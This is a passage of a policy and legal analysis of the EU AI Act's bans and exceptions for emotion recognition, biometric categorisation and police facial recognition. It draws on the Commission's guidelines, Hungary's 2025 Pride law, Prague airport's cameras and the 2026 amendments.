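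Ethnicity needs a separate argument, because software can often sort faces by apparent ethnicity much as a human observer would. Accuracy does not justify such a system, since a shop that turns away members of a minority does more harm if its software recognises them reliably. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to ban both public bodies and private companies from sorting people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. Access Now agreed and asked for wording that did not depend on the term "biometric data".

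### Medical uses, safety and the case for regulation

A full ban would also stop uses that people may want for themselves. The Commission's guidelines mention software that helps autistic employees or students and makes workplaces and schools more accessible to blind or deaf people. A blind woman, for example, might want to know whether a colleague looks annoyed. The software will sometimes be wrong, but sighted people also misread faces.

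The data protection authorities called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and favoured a ban, with exceptions for some health and research uses. Access Now accepted the research exception but rejected the one for health, arguing that a ban would protect patients from "a pseudoscientific product". That worry is fair when a hospital wants to diagnose depression from a video call, but much less persuasive against a tool that an adult chooses, understands and can switch off. EU law already requires medical devices to pass safety and performance checks, so a regulator can reject an ineffective device without banning the whole field.

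The Commission's 2021 draft proposed regulating emotion recognition rather than banning it. Most users of the technology would only have had to tell people about it, while police and migration authorities would have faced the duties for high-risk systems. Access Now rightly objected that telling people does nothing about the harm. A job applicant who learns that software is scoring her voice can hardly end the interview without giving up her chance at the job.

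Stricter rules may do more. In the British survey, respondents felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct the software's mistakes and workers could challenge their scores. This suggests that human review reduces resentment, but it doesn't show that the scores are valid.

### What the Act bans in emotion recognition

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 would have banned emotion recognition in workplaces, education, policing and migration. Access Now had called for a full ban, which would also have covered shops, advertising and healthcare. According to Access Now, pressure from member states in the negotiations that followed led to the removal of the bans on police and migration use. It called the result a "two-tiered approach to fundamental rights".

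Article 5(1)(f) of the final Act bans the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Recital 54 classes all other emotion recognition as high-risk.

The Act's own reasoning makes this hard to defend. Recital 44 justifies the ban by the doubtful science and by "the imbalance of power in the context of work or education". The science is just as doubtful when police use these tools, and an asylum seeker has less power over a border guard than most employees have over a manager. Police may have more important reasons than employers to try such tools, but the tools cannot serve those purposes if they do not work.

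Access Now called the safety exception "a gaping loophole". A seller could label an aggression detector as safety equipment and offer it to schools. The Commission tried to close this gap in its guidelines of February 2025. They define safety as the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot rely on the exception to prevent theft or fraud. Therapeutic use means the use of an approved medical device. The ban still covers general monitoring of stress and software meant to detect burnout or depression among staff. Any permitted use must be strictly necessary, and the employer may not reuse the data, for instance to judge performance.

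These limits deal with most relabelled products, but not clearly with Access Now's example. Under the guidelines, a system that infers from voice or gestures that "a student is furious and about to become violent" counts as emotion recognition. Preventing violence protects life and health, so a school could plausibly claim the exception. It would have to show that the system was necessary and that no less intrusive means would work. Given the state of the science, the school's claim ought to fail, but someone would have to challenge it first.

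### Hard cases in the Commission's guidelines

| Use | Treatment in the guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Banned | Workplace |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | High-risk, allowed | The customers are not at work |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment | Banned | "Workplace" includes job applicants |
| A school measures pupils' interest and attention | Banned | Education |
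| A camera warns a professional driver of fatigue | Outside the definition | Fatigue is a physical state |
| A device measures the stress of someone operating a dangerous machine | Allowed if strictly necessary | Safety exception |
| A supermarket camera looks for customers about to commit a robbery | High-risk, allowed with safeguards | The system must not track employees |
| Software infers a mood from the wording of a text | Outside the ban | No biometric data |

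The driver-fatigue monitor is the easiest case. A haulage company can use one without needing an exception to the ban, which removes a common objection. Canon's smile cameras are more awkward, because they were one of Access Now's main examples of the harm. Under the guidelines, detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, so a system that opens a door for anyone who smiles, and infers nothing about their mood, seems to fall outside the ban.

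In call centres, whether the ban applies can depend on small differences in design. A manager may not score an employee's voice for anger, except for personal training that has no effect on the employee's job. But software could produce a similar score from a transcript, which the ban doesn't cover because it contains no biometric data. Call centres may also track customers' anger. This is meant for purposes such as helping staff cope with difficult callers, but the guidelines don't clearly stop a manager from ranking employees by how angry their customers sound.

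The guidelines mention lie detectors as a police use of emotion recognition but give no example of one at a border. An EU-funded project called iBorderCtrl, which ended in 2019, tested an animated border guard that questioned travellers and analysed their faces for signs of deceit. Such a system fits the definition of emotion recognition because it infers intentions from biometric data. The ban covers only workplaces and schools, so it does not apply to travellers at a border, where the system counts as high-risk if other law permits it. Border guards may therefore be able to use the software on asylum seekers, although an employer may not use it on job applicants. The duties for such high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027, a delay covered in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

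All these readings are provisional, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has since finished its first inspections for prohibited practices, which covered telemarketing among other sectors, according to its announcement *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

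### What the Act bans in biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to categorise people individually and "deduce or infer" their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation.

The ban applies to companies and public bodies alike and has no exception for medicine or safety. A social network, for example, may not guess users' politics from their photographs to send them targeted messages. The guidelines extend the ban to software that merely "claims to be capable" of such an inference, so a seller cannot avoid it by admitting that the product does not work.

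The list omits gender, disability and migration status, although Access Now and the data protection authorities had both asked for gender to be included. Sorting customers by age or gender to personalise adverts is not even high-risk, according to Hogan Lovells, a law firm that analysed the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems. An advertising screen therefore faces no high-risk duties for guessing a viewer's age or gender, but it does face them for guessing that the viewer is bored.

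The word "individually" also limits the ban, because a system that describes a crowd as a whole does not categorise anyone in it. Strangely, the guidelines would ban software that claims to deduce race from a voice but permit software that sorts people by skin colour. The second would be far more useful to a police force that wanted to pick out Black people in a crowd. The guidelines appear to treat skin colour as only a visible feature, like eye colour, but people who discriminate do not use it that way.

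The last part of Article 5(1)(g) exempts "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement" from the ban. Some of this is plainly useful. Developers need to label faces by ethnicity to check whether their software works equally well for everyone. Police who have seized images of child abuse can filter them by age, hair colour or scars to help identify victims, or compare the hands of abusers.

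The phrase about law enforcement can be read on its own, which would let police categorise biometric data however they liked, including by guessing the religion of people filmed at a demonstration. The Commission reads it more narrowly, as permission to label and filter datasets that police already lawfully hold. Recital 30 supports this reading, since it refers to data sets and gives hair and eye colour as examples. Even the narrower reading could cover footage of demonstrations, which police often hold lawfully. A separate EU law forbids police to profile people in ways that lead to discrimination on grounds such as race or religion, but it applies only once there is discrimination to prove. Access Now had wanted inferring such traits to be illegal in itself.

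## The law-enforcement exceptions in the 2024 Act

The Act exempts police from part of its ban on biometric categorisation. Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces only for law enforcement, and it allows that use when strictly necessary for one of three purposes.

### The three purposes

Police may use live RBI for:

1. searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
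2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack", in the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces;
3. locating or identifying a person suspected of a serious crime, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence.

For the third purpose, the crime must appear in Annex II of the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. EDRi's guide for campaigners, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), lists the Annex II crimes, which include terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. The threshold is based on the highest sentence the law allows, not the one a suspect is likely to get, so a fairly minor drug dealer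 might qualify.

The list still permits far less than London's police do, and a police force in the EU that copied their watchlists would be breaking EU law. The list leaves out burglary and ordinary theft, and none of the three purposes covers routine checks on sex offenders under court conditions. The woman arrested in Croydon over a decades-old assault would qualify only if the injury had been grievous.

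The word "foreseeable" is looser. EDRi thinks it permits speculative use and wants national laws to leave it out. A government can nearly always call an attack on its capital foreseeable, but the police would still have to show why they needed to scan a particular place at a particular time.

### The conditions for live use

Police may rely on the three purposes only if their country has passed a law allowing it. Under Article 5(5), the law must specify which purposes and offences the country accepts, and the country must notify the Commission within 30 days of adopting it. A country may accept fewer purposes and offences than the Act allows, or none, but not more.

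The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of whom the system could affect and how, and register the system in an EU database. They also need prior authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must find that the use is necessary, proportionate and limited to the time, area and people strictly required. They must report each use to the data protection authority and to the regulator that enforces the Act. A match alone cannot justify a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone.

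In urgent cases, police in a country that has passed the necessary law can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If a child disappears, for example, they could switch on the cameras at a station within minutes and apply the next day. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, but by then they may have scanned everyone who used the station for a day.

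Under Article 5(2) of the final text, urgency relaxes only the duty to register. Police must still do the impact assessment, although EDRi states that they can skip it. A force that wants to react to a kidnapping within minutes must therefore have done its assessment beforehand, which gives it one more reason to prepare a system before there is anyone to look for.

Article 5(2) permits live RBI only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law whom EDRi cites, takes "confirm" to mean that police must already know who the suspect is. His reading would rule out speculative searches, but it is hard to reconcile with the third purpose, which expressly includes identifying a suspect. A court might well accept a search for an unnamed robber whose face is on film.

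### Weaker rules for recorded footage

The Act treats retrospective RBI as high-risk rather than prohibited. Article 26(10) adds some conditions for police.

| | Live RBI by police | Retrospective RBI by police |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed, with duties |
| Crimes covered | Annex II, maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| New national law required by the Act | Yes | No |
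| Who authorises a search for a suspect | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority subject to judicial review |
| Latest time to ask | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Within 48 hours |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The largest gap is an exception for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect, based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera films a man breaking a shop window, the police can compare his face with a database without a judge's approval. This is probably one of the most common uses of the technology on recordings.

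Article 26(10) forbids untargeted use that has no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a missing person, but such a link is easy to find. One broken window at a march of 50,000 people is enough, and the main protection for the other marchers is then the requirement that each search be strictly necessary for investigating that offence.

EDRi complains that in some countries the administrative authority approving a search may itself be a police body. This is a fair criticism of the rule on recordings, which doesn't require the authority to be independent, but less so of the rule on live use, which does. EDRi also regarded retrospective police use as banned in practice until countries updated their laws, but Article 26(10) doesn't make such use conditional on new laws and only lets countries set stricter rules.

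Much therefore depends on where live use ends. The Act's definition of real-time RBI includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by saving footage and searching it a few minutes later, but it does not specify how long such a delay can be. A search the next morning would most likely count as retrospective, even if police were looking for the same marchers.

### National security and secrecy

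Article 2(3) exempts from the Act any AI system that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EDRi calls this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and cites the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's (ECNL) argument that the EU's treaties do not permit blanket security exceptions.

The national security exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for that purpose. If ordinary police use cameras installed for national security to look for robbers, the Act applies to that use. But the Act doesn't define national security, and usually only the government that invokes it will know what the cameras were for. To challenge the exemption, somebody would have to find out about the system and go to court.

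The public cannot see most of the records on how authorities use these systems. Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a closed section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Their reports on remote biometric identification leave out "sensitive operational data", and the Commission publishes only aggregated figures. The Act also does not require police to tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.

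In December 2023, Access Now asked whether the final text would open these powers to public scrutiny, and it mostly does not. Anyone may complain to the regulator under Article 85, but people who never learn they were scanned will not know to complain. Travellers have even less protection at border checkpoints, where the ban on live RBI does not apply because the Act does not count border control areas as publicly accessible.

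### Whether the Act works as a manual

When negotiators announced the deal, Carme Artigas, the Spanish minister who had led the talks for the Council, said the text had "no loopholes" undermining fundamental rights. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, called the rule on RBI "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now answered that the rule was "a guidebook on how to use a technology" that has no place in a democracy. Parliament's negotiators said the exceptions were narrow because they required prior authorisation and covered only a fixed list of crimes.

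Breton's description contradicts itself, and Artigas's claim is inconsistent with Articles 2(3) and 26(10). The negotiators have a better argument in Article 5(5). The Act doesn't authorise any police force to scan a crowd, and under recital 38 it isn't meant to provide the legal basis for processing personal data. A national parliament has to decide whether to allow it. Access Now is right that the Act then gives the parliament a procedure to copy, but live police use is completely banned in a country that passes no law.

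The coalition also objected that the Act would lend legitimacy to live public facial recognition, which was already open to challenge. According to EDRi, no EU country had explicitly allowed it before, and no data protection authority was known to have approved its use by police. Yet EDRi accepts that the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, doesn't expressly prohibit it. The Act made this doubtful practice unlawful by default, but easier to defend in any country that adopts the exceptions. Courts can still strike down a national law that adopts them if it violates fundamental rights.

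The worry about equipment has the most support in the Act's text. Article 5 prohibits selling, putting into service or using a banned biometric categorisation system, but for live RBI it prohibits only the use. A city can therefore buy the software, install the cameras and train its staff without breaching the ban. EDRi argues that permanent systems would be unlawful because the exceptions concern specific threats, and recital 34 calls for limits on time and place. Those limits determine when police may switch the system on, but don't require anyone to take it down afterwards.

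The coalition's complaint about recordings is also well founded. The Act sets many conditions on live searches but relatively few on searches of recorded footage, though either can reveal who attended a rally.

### Hungary

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament voted 136 to 27 to make it an offence to hold or attend events that violated the country's "child protection" legislation, Euronews reported. In practice, the law applied to Pride marches, and people who attended one faced fines of up to about €500. It also allowed police to use facial recognition for all petty offences, including jaywalking, rather than only those punishable by detention, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*.

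None of the three purposes the Act allows covers such cases. Attending a banned march is not an offence listed in Annex II, and the penalty is a fine. AlgorithmWatch made this point in a petition asking the Commission to intervene. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, called the plan a clear breach, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ surveillance*. Laura Caroli, a former parliamentary adviser who worked on the Act, argued that Hungary could not avoid the Act's restrictions by citing national security or presenting Pride as a terrorist threat, as heise online's *Pride parades* reported.

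But the ban applies only if the police identify people live. A Commission spokesperson said that whether the Hungarian law was legal under the Act depended on this. According to a legal analysis published by EDRi, the Hungarian system analyses still images on request. An officer who takes a still from protest footage the next day and sends it for comparison is probably doing retrospective RBI, and the Act's rules on that had not yet taken effect. The analysis argued that the law also breached the Law Enforcement Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which apply to both live and retrospective searches.

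Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with a record turnout, estimated at 200,000 to 300,000 people. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that facial recognition vans were spotted there and at a second march, in Pécs. The turnout is some evidence against the claim that cameras keep people away from protests, though many marchers presumably came because the government had tried to stop them.

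More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate. A year later, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged". This may be partly because member states had until August 2025, six months after the bans began, to appoint regulators and set penalties. The Budapest march took place during those six months, but the Pécs march took place in October, after the deadline.

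Political change then achieved more than the Act had. In April 2026, Viktor Orbán's government lost the election, and the EU's Court of Justice found that the child protection law violated EU law. Wahl (2026) reports in *Hungary* that prosecutors dropped their charges against the organisers of both marches in June.

The wider police power to use facial recognition remained in force after the government that introduced it left office. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported on 18 June that the police had accepted that year's Budapest Pride, but six organisations were still asking the new government to repeal the 2025 rules. They wanted the facial recognition law restored to its earlier form, and then a public consultation on how serious an offence should be before police may use the technology.

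Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 on 13 October 2026 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The article doesn't mention facial recognition, so the police probably still have the power to use it. If so, they have lost their main ground for using it against Pride, but could still use it against people at other banned demonstrations.

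### Prague airport, private cameras and national laws

The ban seems to have worked in Czechia, though slowly. EDRi credits the Act with forcing the police to switch off their live cameras at Prague airport in August 2025. If that is right, the police had breached the ban for six months, and no authority had announced a penalty by February 2026. Still, the case counts against the argument that the Act mainly legitimises such systems, because the cameras had been running since 2018 under the older data protection rules.

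The ban would not have applied if a shop in the terminal had scanned customers' faces for its own purposes. The shop would instead have been subject to the GDPR, which restricts the use of biometric data but makes an exception for consent. EDRi treats private use as already prohibited, which is roughly right for covert scanning of passers-by but too broad for private use in general. Korff adds that "law enforcement" in the Act may include private bodies with a policing task, such as banks that check for money laundering. That would bring more organisations under the ban, but also let more of them seek to use its exceptions.

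In 2024 EDRi expected Austria and Germany to be the countries most open to a full national ban. Austria's government had formally objected that the exceptions to the ban on live remote biometric identification (RBI) "are too far-reaching", and the German parliament had held a hearing that explored a ban. A later government can abandon either position, so EDRi prefers an explicit national ban to blocking any law that would authorise live RBI. It concedes, however, that parliament might weaken a bill. In a country with little enthusiasm for a ban, campaigners may do better not to seek one.

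Article 5(5) lets a country choose which crimes from the Act's list its exceptions will cover. Hungary's 2025 law is not a model for governments that want to use the exceptions, because it covers jaywalking, which isn't on the list.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In June 2026, Parliament and the member states adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments did not change the bans on biometric practices, but added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

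The main change for biometrics is a delay to the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. These systems include RBI, along with the emotion recognition and sensitive biometric categorisation that the Act doesn't ban. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies meant to supervise and certify the systems.

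The 2024 Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendments extend this permission to organisations that use the systems, so a police force could check whether its own software misidentifies members of minorities more often, instead of relying on the manufacturer's tests.

The delay matters most for recorded footage, because Article 26(10) is one of the postponed duties. Until December 2027, police can search footage of a demonstration for faces without authorisation under the AI Act, though they still need a justification under data protection law and must meet any requirements of their national law. Some forces will have longer, because the 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties began.
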